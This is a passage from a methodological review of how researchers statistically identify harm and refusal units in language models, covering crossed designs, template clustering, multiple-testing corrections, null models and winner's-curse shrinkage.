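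| Unit | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered | Usual contrast | Effect of harmfulness | Effect of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The usual contrast gives units P, Q and R the same score, although P follows harmfulness, Q follows refusal, and R is active only when both are present. A unit with averages of 3, 2, 2 and 1 would have the same harmfulness and refusal effects as R, so all four averages are worth reporting.

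The weakness of this design is that researchers can choose whether a prompt is harmful but not whether the model refuses it. The harmful requests that a safety-trained model answers are unusual. Some are mild or ambiguous, and in others the model may have failed to detect the harm. The harmless requests that it refuses tend to contain alarming words. The estimated effect of refusal can therefore include the effects of severity or vocabulary, unless researchers also match the four groups on both. The groups are also specific to one model. After fine-tuning, the model may answer a prompt that it used to refuse, which moves the prompt to a different group.

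### Do models represent harmfulness and refusal separately?

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both harmful and harmless prompts, including some of each that the model refused and some that it answered. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed markers that follow the instruction. At each position, they found the centres of the refused harmful prompts and the answered harmless prompts, then checked which centre the answered harmful prompts and the refused harmless prompts were closer to. The prompts grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the whole prompt.

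Subtracting one centre from another gives a direction in activation space. Zhao, Huang and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-2, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 perpendicular ones. They also asked models to reply "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for a harmless request switched the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

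If this is right, the token at which a researcher reads the activations affects which units a contrast selects. Reading the activations at the end of the whole prompt would favour units related to refusal, even if the researcher calls those units harm detectors.

Several papers support the separation. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families, with the widest gap in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds the two "partially distinct" over longer conversations. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also separates refusal from the ability to produce harmful content, showing that damaging either one left the other intact.

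*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), however, reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, prompts' positions along the harmfulness direction depended largely on which token ended the instruction. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the intervention on judgments of harm. The harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23 percent at first, but none in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same size. The paper also suggests that the relation between harmfulness and refusal varies by model, since refusal depended on a narrow harmfulness signal in OLMo-3 and on broader moral content in Llama-3.1.

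The choice of comparison group can also distort a cosine. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, computed one direction from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones, and another from answered harmless prompts to refused harmless ones. The cosine between the two directions was 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as partial overlap. But both directions start from the same group. If the centres of the three groups were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle and the cosine would be 0.5, so 0.41 is not evidence that the two kinds of refusal have anything in common. Reblitz-Richardson gave little weight to a cosine of 0.977 between harmfulness and refusal at one position in GPT-OSS for a similar reason, because the two contrasts overlapped.

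Nearly all of this evidence is about directions, which combine thousands of activations, so it doesn't directly apply to individual units. With two neurons, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet each depends on both neurons. So harmfulness and refusal could have separate directions even if searches for "harm neurons" and "refusal neurons" selected mostly the same units. Determining whether the selected units overlap in this way would require a crossed design applied to the units themselves.

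### Prompts from the same template

Benchmark prompts are seldom the independent draws that the standard error requires, because they often come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out. If twenty prompts all ask how to commit some crime "without getting caught", a unit's activations on them will be similar partly because the wording is. The within-template correlation measures this similarity:

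$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between templates}}{\text{variance between templates} + \text{variance within templates}}$$

With $m$ prompts per template, the design effect is the factor by which the clustering inflates the variance of an average. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

If a pool has 200 prompts, 20 from each of 10 templates, and prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 200 prompts then carry as much information as about 30 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard errors grow by the square root of the design effect, which is about 2.6 here. Suppose a unit has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean differs by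 0.3 between two such pools. Treating the prompts as independent gives a standard error of 0.1 and a p-value of about 0.003. The corrected standard error is 0.26, and the p-value is about 0.26.

Writing more prompts from the same templates adds little information. If prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, 2,000 prompts split evenly among ten templates are equivalent to only 33 independent prompts, while 100 templates with two prompts each are equivalent to 154. A correlation of that size is plausible. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 among repeated answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

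The correlation $\rho$ between prompts that share a template differs from unit to unit. For a unit that responds only to a template's wording, $\rho$ is close to 1 and the effective sample is 10, while for a unit unaffected by the template, the effective sample may be close to 200. Ordinary t-tests therefore overstate significance most for the units that are most sensitive to wording. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence from the data but need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5 percent level give false positives 8 to 12 percent of the time. With only ten templates a side, it is safer to average each unit's activations within each template and run the t-test on those averages.

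The correction is different if every template appears in both pools, filled with a harmful request in one and a harmless request in the other. Subtracting then cancels the template's general effect on a unit, so applying the design effect to each pool would overstate the uncertainty. The researcher can instead compute one harmful-minus-harmless difference per template and test whether those differences average zero.

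### Splitting by template and source

Researchers often select units on some of the prompts and then test them on a confirmation set, which is held out of selection and used only once. Assigning prompts to the two sets at random doesn't make the test independent when many of them share a template. If a template has 20 prompts and each is equally likely to go to either set, the probability that all 20 end up in the same set is about two in a million. Almost every template will therefore appear in both sets, and a unit that responds to a template's wording will pass the confirmation test.

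The remedy is to assign whole groups.

1. Label each prompt with its source, its template and, if it is a paraphrase or a rewrite, the original it came from. Matched partners belong to the same group.
2. Search the combined pools for near-duplicates, including across sources, and merge any groups that share them. When Fomin checked the 18 datasets, 10.5 percent of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign.
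3. Assign each group at random to the selection set or the confirmation set.
4. For a stricter test, reserve entire sources for confirmation, both harmful and harmless.

Reserving sources makes a large difference. The ordinary probe in Fomin's study had an AUC of 0.996, where AUC is the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. The AUC fell to 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset not used to train the probe. The accuracy gap was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts, so using only such datasets does not avoid the problem.

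Sources with different names may also be closely related. When Fomin left either AdvBench or HarmBench out of the training data, the probe recognized an average of 71 percent of the omitted prompts. Leaving out both reduced the average to 45 percent, because the two collections produce similar activations. Selecting units on AdvBench and confirming them on HarmBench is therefore a weaker test than it appears, and a researcher who has other harmful sources should keep AdvBench and HarmBench on the same side of the split.

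## Testing a million units at once

Even with well-chosen prompts, a search can select units by chance. Top-k selection always returns k units, and the highest scores expected by chance rise with the number of candidates ranked. To judge a list of safety units, a researcher needs to know what the same search would have returned if no unit truly responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts.

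### What a search finds in noise

*Tripwire* counts 1,060,864 candidate neurons in Qwen2.5-7B and compares 200 harmful prompts with 200 harmless ones. Dividing each neuron's mean difference between the two classes by its standard deviation across prompts within a class gives a standardized effect, $d$, that puts all the neurons on one scale. With 200 independent prompts per class, the standard error of a small $d$ is about 0.1.

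The table shows what each selection rule would return on average if no neuron in the model truly differed between the two classes.

| Rule | Observed $d$ | Neurons selected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected test at the 5% level | beyond ±0.20 | about 53,000 |
| Top 1,000 | above 0.31 | 1,000 |
| Single highest neuron | about 0.49 | 1 |
| Bonferroni correction (explained below) | beyond ±0.55 | 0.05 |

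Every neuron in that top 1,000 would have an uncorrected p-value below 0.002. A reader who saw only those neurons, and not the million that weren't selected, would probably find the evidence strong.

### A cut-off that noise also passes

Some researchers select every unit above a cut-off instead of a fixed number. This doesn't help if the cut-off comes from the scores themselves. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, work on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of many parallel modules. They look for safety-critical neurons in the "shared experts", the modules that process every token. Within each module they take the absolute mean differences $|\Delta_j|$, compute their average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and select neuron $j$ if

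$$\frac{|\Delta_j| - \mu}{\sigma} > 2$$

This rule compares each neuron with the others in its module and ignores the neuron's own standard error, so it is not a significance test. If the mean differences are Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, their absolute values have an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. The cut-off is then 0.80 + 2 × 0.60 = 2.00, and 4.5 percent of pure noise lies beyond it. More prompts would shrink the noise and the cut-off together, so the share would still be 4.5 percent. By Cantelli's inequality, the rule can never select more than 20 percent of a module, whatever the data.

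Meng and colleagues write that safety neurons typically make up 1 to 3 percent of a module. A share of 3 percent under this rule is not evidence that safety is sparse, because the rule would select a small share even if every neuron contributed. The calculation also does not show that the selected neurons are noise, because noise and large, real differences can produce the same share.

Another weakness is that the rule uses raw differences. Zhang and Cao (2009), in *A close examination of double filtering with fold change and t test*, point out that ranking genes by raw difference assumes they all have the same variance, while a t statistic uses a separate variance for each gene. Suppose again that no neuron truly differs, but that one neuron in twenty has a standard error five times as large as the rest. The rule would then select 2.7 percent of the neurons, and about 96 percent of those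 would be neurons with the larger standard error.

SEAL++, a variant of the method, penalizes changes to the selected neurons during safety training, so comparing it with plain SEAL gives a rough indication of those neurons' value. After an attacker's fine-tuning, SEAL++ had a lower attack success rate than plain SEAL in two of the four models and a higher one in the other two.

### Welch's t-test and two corrections

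Dividing each mean difference by its own standard error deals with unequal variances between neurons. A neuron's variance may also differ between the two pools, and Welch's version of the t-test allows for that. It uses the standard error given earlier, with separate standard deviations for harmful and harmless prompts, and adjusts the degrees of freedom, which determine how heavy the tails of the reference distribution are:

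$$\nu = \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_H^2}{n_H} + \dfrac{s_N^2}{n_N}\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_H^2/n_H)^2}{n_H-1} + \dfrac{(s_N^2/n_N)^2}{n_N-1}}$$

In the toy case with three prompts per class, one outlier made unit B far more variable on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Adjusting for this lowers the test's degrees of freedom from 4 to about 2 and raises the p-value from 0.38 to 0.42. With 200 prompts per class, the adjustment matters little. Units that are inactive on most prompts and very active on a few, as sparse-autoencoder features tend to be, are a more serious concern at that size. Their very small p-values can be badly wrong because they depend on the far tail of a distribution that only roughly describes the unit's average.

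The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which is also how geneticists set the genome-wide threshold. In Qwen2.5-7B, with 200 prompts per class, a neuron needs an observed $d$ of about 0.55 to pass. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5 percent, regardless of how the neurons depend on one another. But a neuron whose true $d$ is 0.5 has only about a 30 percent chance of passing, and one whose true $d$ is 0.3 has less than a 1 percent chance.

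Researchers who can tolerate a few false positives usually control the false discovery rate (FDR) instead, which is the expected share of selected units that have no true difference. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

It then selects the first $k$ units. Here are ten invented units, with $\alpha = 0.05$:

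| Rank | p-value | Limit $k\alpha/m$ | Within limit? | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.050 | no | no |

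The last rank within its limit is 4, so the procedure selects four units, including the third, even though it exceeded its own limit. An uncorrected test would select five, and a Bonferroni correction would select two. The reasoning is that ten tests at a cut-off of 0.018 should give at most 0.18 false positives on average. Four units passed, so the estimated false share is 0.18 / 4, or 4.5 percent.

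### Correlated units and shuffled labels

The FDR is an average over hypothetical repetitions of a study, and a single study can be far from that average when the tests are correlated. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, shuffled the group labels in thousands of biological datasets, so that no real difference remained, and then applied Benjamini-Hochberg. More than 95 percent of the DNA methylation datasets gave no findings, as expected. The rest sometimes gave many, up to 20 percent of all features. In small metabolite datasets with about 65 features, the figure occasionally reached 85 percent. A long list of significant units therefore does not prove that any of them are real.

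Neurons in the same layer are likely to vary together. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 37,888 of the neurons that *Tripwire* counts, and all of them are weighted sums of the same 3,584 numbers. If the harmful prompts in a sample happen to shift those numbers slightly, thousands of neurons shift too. The 53,000 chance findings above are only an average, so the actual number could be much smaller or larger.

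Kanduri and colleagues also planted real effects and compared the corrections. Bonferroni consistently produced few false positives but found the fewest real effects. Benjamini-Hochberg found the most real effects, but many of its runs had a lot of false positives. Benjamini-Yekutieli, a more cautious variant, fell in between, as did a method based on resampling.

Shuffling labels can also replace the correction altogether. The activations have already been recorded, so the extra work is only arithmetic:

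1. Shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the 400 prompts, keeping all the activations of each prompt together.
2. Recompute $d$ for every unit and write down the largest absolute value in the model.
3. Repeat this, say, 999 times.
4. Select the units whose real $|d|$ exceeds 95 percent of the recorded maxima.

Shuffling keeps each prompt's activations together, so it preserves the correlations between units. If many neurons are near copies of one another, the maxima will be lower than for a million independent neurons, and the threshold will be less strict than Bonferroni's. If $b$ of the $B$ shuffled maxima are at least as large as the real maximum, the p-value for the whole search is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

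*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applied this test to the difference between two classes of prompts. The largest real difference was 31.55, while the maxima from 200 shuffles averaged 1.43 and none came close to the real value. The test used raw differences because dividing by the standard deviation had inflated the scores under random labels. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, ran a similar test over 1,089 locations in the model and took its headline numbers from held-out data rather than from the best location.

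The shuffling has to match the study's design. With matched pairs, labels should be swapped only within a pair, and labels for prompts from the same template should move together. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) swaps labels within pairs and repeats the whole selection step on the swapped labels. It treats a result as untestable if either selection or evaluation has fewer than eight pairs.

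Shuffling also can't fix a badly chosen contrast, because it tests only whether the two pools differ in any way at all.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the FDR differently, using model-X knockoffs. For each feature, the method generates a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the labels. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the labels clearly better than its copy does. This is more demanding than a t-test, because the feature must carry information about the labels that the other features lack. The method also requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, which is impractical for tens of thousands of features, so it first keeps only the most active ones. That preselection is fairly safe because it doesn't use the labels.

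### The filters in *Tripwire*

*Tripwire* uses one of the most careful selection procedures in this literature. Zhao and colleagues pass every neuron through three filters and then rank the survivors:

1. **Direction.** The average activation must be higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.
2. **Significance.** The neuron must pass a Welch t-test, with Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5 percent across all neurons in all layers.
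3. **Specificity.** The neuron must not be similarly active on ordinary tasks, for which they use 200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With averages $\mu_h$ on harmful prompts, $\mu_s$ on harmless ones and $\mu_u$ on MMLU, they compute $\rho = (\mu_u - \mu_s)/(\mu_h - \mu_s)$ and drop neurons with $\rho$ above 0.5.
4. **Ranking.** They sort the remaining neurons by AUROC, another name for the AUC, and keep the top $N$.

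According to Zhao and colleagues, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure puts a statistical upper bound on the share of mis-selected neurons. Under its usual assumptions it does, but the bound applies to the full set of neurons that pass the significance filter. The defence uses only the few thousand that remain after the specificity filter and the ranking.

*Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) shows that shortening a list in this way can invalidate the bound. In the paper's introductory example, filtering doubles the share of false discoveries from one sixth to one third, because the filter disproportionately keeps the kind of hypothesis that is more often false. Benjamini-Hochberg followed by a filter also exceeded its stated error rate in the paper's simulations.

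The specificity filter could do the same. If a neuron responds equally to all three kinds of prompt and passed the significance test by luck, its harmful average probably came out too high and its harmless average too low, by similar amounts. Its MMLU average then falls about halfway between them, so $\rho$ is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it, and the filter keeps about half of such neurons. Suppose 1,000 neurons pass the significance test and 50 of them are false. If the filter keeps 25 of the false ones but only 100 of the 950 real ones, the false share rises from 5 to 20 percent. Ranking by AUROC tends to lower the false share, since neurons with stronger evidence tend to rank higher. The final share may be below 5 percent, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

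There are several ways to restore a guarantee. A Bonferroni threshold is the simplest, because a list that probably contains no false positives still contains none after someone shortens it. Katsevich and colleagues propose a less strict method, Focused BH, which puts the filter into the estimate of the false share. If $F(t)$ is the set that remains after filtering the units with p-values up to $t$, the method uses the largest $t$ for which

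$$\frac{m\,t}{|F(t)|} \le \alpha$$

For a filter that keeps the 1,000 smallest p-values in Qwen2.5-7B, $t$ could be at most 4.7 in 100,000, which corresponds to an observed $d$ of about 0.41. The proof covers positively dependent p-values and filters that never return fewer units when the p-values get smaller. It is unclear whether *Tripwire*'s specificity filter, which uses a third pool of prompts, meets the condition on filters. If a researcher wants to choose $N$ after looking at the list, *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* (Katsevich and Ramdas, 2018) gives bounds that hold for a series of nested lists at once.

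A bigger problem is that the two classes differ on almost every neuron. A selected neuron counts as a false discovery only if the classes don't differ on it at all. If they differ on 95 percent of neurons, 1,000 neurons drawn from the model at random would satisfy the guarantee, because only 5 percent of them are expected to be false discoveries. Many correctly selected neurons might contribute nothing to defense, even if Zhao and colleagues are right that "every mis-selected neuron contributes nothing to defense".

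The defence reduces successful attacks by holding the selected neurons at their average activation on harmful prompts, which leads the model to refuse. Holding about 2,500 neurons this way on every request cut the average attack success rate on Llama-2-7B from 43.0 to 0.8 percent, but also lowered the model's score on a general conversation benchmark from 4.94 to 4.31. Holding about 3,600 neurons selected by a probe did worse on both measures, with an attack success rate of 3.3 percent and a benchmark score of 4.23. Zhao and colleagues credit the FDR and specificity control for the difference. But the two sets also differ in size and in how the neurons were scored, and the significance test removed few neurons, so it is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Rerunning the comparison without the significance filter would show how much it contributes.

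### Testing against a minimum effect

Geneticists have the same difficulty when they compare tissues. *Topconfects* (Harrison, Pattison and colleagues, 2019) reports that 13,784 of 17,932 genes differed significantly in activity between breast tumours and normal tissue. When more than three quarters of the candidates pass, testing whether each difference is zero does little to identify which ones deserve attention.

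A better null hypothesis is that the difference is too small to matter. The researcher names a minimum effect $\tau$ and tests whether the true effect is larger than that in either direction. In the method that *Topconfects* builds on, called TREAT, the p-value is calculated for the least favourable case, a true effect of exactly $\tau$:

$$p = P\!\left(T \ge \frac{|\hat d| - \tau}{\text{SE}}\right) + P\!\left(T \ge \frac{|\hat d| + \tau}{\text{SE}}\right)$$

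Here $\hat d$ is the observed effect and $T$ follows a t distribution. TREAT tests differences in gene activity, so using it for a standardized effect is an approximation. A neuron with an observed $d$ of 0.35 and a standard error of 0.1 has a p-value of about 0.0005 against zero but 0.07 against a minimum effect of 0.2. It would need an observed $d$ of about 0.75 to pass a Bonferroni correction against that minimum in Qwen2.5-7B.

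Testing against a minimum effect size also prevents neurons with very small effects from passing just because the sample is large. With 20,000 prompts per class, a neuron with a true $d$ of 0.06 would usually pass a Bonferroni-corrected test against zero but almost never pass a test against 0.2.

Requiring a small p-value and, separately, an observed effect above 0.2 does not test whether the true effect exceeds 0.2. *edgeR v4*, which describes a widely used genetics package, warns that such combinations can lose control of the FDR. *Filtering, FDR and power* likewise says that a list shortened by effect size no longer has the stated share of false positives, although the FDR did hold for some combinations in its simulations. The problem is that a neuron with an observed $d$ of 0.21 and a standard error of 0.1 passes both cut-offs, even though its true effect could easily be below 0.2.

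Choosing the minimum effect is hard. Harrison and colleagues set the FDR at 5 percent and report, for each gene, the largest minimum effect at which it would still be selected, so they don't have to fix a minimum in advance. Ranking genes in the tumour data by this "confident effect size" gave a very different top 20 from ranking them by p-value. The p-value ranking had favoured genes with small but consistent differences.

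For safety units, a researcher could set the minimum absolute $d$ by running the same contrast on two harmless collections from different sources as a control. If 99 percent of neurons had an absolute $d$ below 0.6 in that comparison, 0.6 would be a sensible minimum for harmful against harmless prompts, because differences up to that size would be normal between collections. This minimum would be imperfect, because two harmless collections may differ more or less than a harmful and a harmless collection do.

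The data would then determine the number of selected units. Zhao and colleagues fixed $N$ in advance because they saw no clear AUROC cutoff. If a test against a minimum effect selected 800 neurons, a top 1,000 would be roughly right, but if it selected 300,000, the top 1,000 would be an arbitrary subset of the neurons in a very widespread response.

### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found active spots in its brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, whose trained weights were all replaced with random ones. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences from IMDb through the model and correlated the main components of each layer's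 activations with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some components passed an uncorrected test at the 5 percent level, although the network had learned nothing. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment with better than trivial accuracy.

According to the paper, the correlations would probably not survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Neither correction addresses the problem with the probe, which is that random weights still pass on information about the words in a sentence, and words like "awful" reveal the sentiment. In a fuller test with 1,000 sentences, the researchers compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 randomly initialized copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment far better than chance, but the results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies at any layer.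 For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

The trained model did better at geography, which the researchers tested by predicting the coordinates of places from activations in Pythia-160m. The model's word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, already explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained model was clearly ahead by the end.

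Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, as the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing findings against several such null models. They would answer different questions in a search for safety units:

| Null model | Question for a safety contrast |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Do the two pools of prompts differ at all? |
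| Fully random weights | Are the differences larger than an untrained network would show? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Do the layers add anything to the words themselves? |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | Do single neurons stand out more than arbitrary mixtures of neurons? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Did the differences appear with later training, such as safety training? |

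The random-weight test would be especially useful when harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. An untrained network cannot recognize harm, so any large differences in its activations must come from vocabulary, length or format. Neuron 4,127 in a random network does not correspond to neuron 4,127 in the trained one, so the comparison must use a summary of the whole search, such as the $d$ of the 1,000th-ranked neuron. Testing one summary also requires far fewer random networks than testing each neuron separately. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, which is adequate for a single test but far too large for a million.

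The random network is a weak null because ordinary language training will produce neurons that respond to weapons or drugs, whether or not the model ever learns to refuse. The model before safety training is therefore a stricter null. Chen and colleagues used this kind of comparison when they scored neurons by how much safety training changed them.

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to test groups of neurons. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided image classifiers into clusters of neurons and compared each cluster with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. They combined the results for each network and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across networks. Important clusters were more common than chance would predict, but clusters were not always more important on average than random sets.

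Beating a null model does not establish what a unit does. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested sparse-autoencoder features that were active disproportionately often before a particular token. This criterion rejected all 16 artificial null features. But when the researchers removed the features that had passed, only 45 percent of those they could evaluate affected the prediction of their own token more than other predictions. The figure for control features with similar activity was 0.5 percent, so the criterion was informative but often wrong.

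Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a mathematical reason for such gaps. Ordinary prompts show how a model behaves only for the activations they produce, and an intervention can push the model outside that range. Two models could therefore have the same recorded activations and outputs, and the same p-value for every feature, yet respond differently when someone switches a feature off. In the paper's single-feature experiments, a linear probe predicted the direction of the effect correctly in only 17 to 35 percent of cases. The model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in activation, predicted it correctly in 91 to 97 percent.

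## Correcting effect sizes inflated by selection

A unit that passes a strict test probably does respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, but its measured effect is probably too large. The observed effect, $\hat d$, is the true effect $d$ plus sampling error. Ranking units by $\hat d$ therefore favours both units with large true effects and units with positive sampling error. The resulting overestimation is called the winner's curse, and it also inflated early findings in genetics.

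Suppose 1,000 units all have a true $d$ of 0.3. With 200 prompts per class, the standard error is about 0.1, and the highest of the 1,000 estimates will be around 0.62. On new prompts, the expected estimate for that unit is 0.3, the same as for the others.

Selecting neurons by a significance threshold also inflates their effect sizes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Bonferroni cut-off is an observed $d$ of about 0.55. The few neurons with a true $d$ of 0.3 that pass it will have an average observed $d$ of 0.58. Those with a true $d$ of 0.5 that pass will average 0.61, so the two groups look almost the same. At a true $d$ of 0.8, nearly every neuron passes and the inflation disappears. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that the relative overestimate falls as power rises, and that when power is below 50 percent, the usual confidence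 interval around a significant result contains the true value less often than it should.

### The normal model

Correcting the inflation requires an assumption about how large true effects usually are. In the simplest model, the true effects of all units follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and each estimate adds normal error with standard deviation SE. The expected true effect of a unit is then an average of its estimate and zero, each weighted by its precision:

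$$E[d \mid \hat d\,] = \frac{\hat d/\text{SE}^2 + 0/\tau^2}{1/\text{SE}^2 + 1/\tau^2} = \hat d \cdot \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

For example, a unit might have an observed $d$ of 0.6 in a model where $\tau$ is 0.2. With 200 prompts per class, SE² is 0.01 and the fraction is 0.04/0.05, so the estimate shrinks to 0.48. With 50 prompts per class, SE² is 0.04, the fraction is one half, and the estimate shrinks to 0.30. The remaining uncertainty, as a standard deviation, is 0.09 in the first case and 0.14 in the second.

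The table applies the same model to the 1,000 highest of Qwen2.5-7B's million or so candidate neurons, treating them as independent.

| Prompts per class | Average observed $d$ of the top 1,000 | Their average true $d$ | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 25% |
| 800 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 6% |

The smallest study reports the largest effects, although its selected units are the weakest. Comparing two papers by the effect sizes of their safety neurons could therefore easily lead a reader to prefer the worse one.

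The formula starts from the observed value, so it gives the same answer whether the researcher picked the unit for its high score or at random. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) illustrates this with 10,000 simulated experiments. Among those that passed a significance threshold, the unadjusted estimates were too high on average. The shrunken estimates were unbiased whatever the threshold, provided the assumed distribution of true effects was correct. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to that assumption after selection.

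### Estimating the spread from all the units

Nobody knows $\tau$ in advance, but a million units are plenty to estimate it from. The variance of the observed effects across units should be about $\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2$. If that variance is 0.05 and $\text{SE}^2$ is 0.01, then $\tau^2$ is about 0.04. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior distribution from the data. If the effects centre on a value other than zero, the researcher can estimate that value too and shrink toward it.

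The James-Stein estimator does nearly the same thing in one step. For $m$ units with equal standard errors, it multiplies every estimate by

$$1 - \frac{(m-2)\,\text{SE}^2}{\sum_i \hat d_i^{\,2}}$$

In the example, the average squared estimate is 0.05, so the multiplier is again 0.8. With three or more independent estimates, this shrinkage reduces the expected total squared error whatever the true effects are, though it can make the estimate for a particular unit worse.

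A more flexible method, which the statistician Bradley Efron developed for selection bias, doesn't assume a normal distribution of true effects. It uses Tweedie's formula. With $z = \hat d/\text{SE}$, and $p(z)$ for the density of observed scores across all units, the expected true value on the same scale is

$$E[\mu \mid z] = z + \frac{d}{dz}\log p(z)$$

If far more units score just below 5 than just above it, a score of 5 was probably inflated by chance. The slope of $\log p$ is then negative, so the formula lowers the estimate. When $p$ is normal, the formula gives the same result as the simple model. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014) applies the formula to gene activity in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy controls. The correction lowered the most extreme gene's score from 5.29 to 4.09.

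The weakness of this method is that it relies on the slope of the density in the tail, where there are few units to estimate it from. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, found that the original version sometimes failed to lower the estimates for top genetic variants. Constraining the shape of the density gave somewhat more consistent results.

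The importance of this correction depends on the contrast. If the harmful and harmless prompts come from unrelated collections, $\tau$ might be 1 rather than 0.2. With 200 prompts per class, the multiplier would then be 0.99, and the winner's curse would hardly be worth correcting. But the large $\tau$ may come mostly from differences in topic, length and format. Shrinkage doesn't remove these, because it corrects only for sampling error and they are true differences between the two pools. The correction matters more for small sets of carefully matched prompts, where the effects are smaller and the estimates may be noisier.

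### A few units with very large effects

The normal model lowers every estimate by the same proportion, which works poorly if a few units respond far more strongly than the rest. Suppose a unit has an observed $d$ of 1.5 and a standard error of 0.1. With $\tau$ at 0.2, the model shrinks the estimate to 1.2, a correction of three standard errors, even though the observed effect is 15 standard errors from zero. If refusal depended on a few exceptional neurons, the normal model would underestimate the effects of those neurons in particular.

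A prior with heavier tails avoids this. Suppose 99.9 percent of units come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the other 0.1 percent from one with a standard deviation of 1. An observed effect of 0.6 still shrinks to 0.48, because the unit almost certainly belongs to the first group. An observed effect of 1.5 shrinks only to 1.49, because the first group would almost never produce a value that large.

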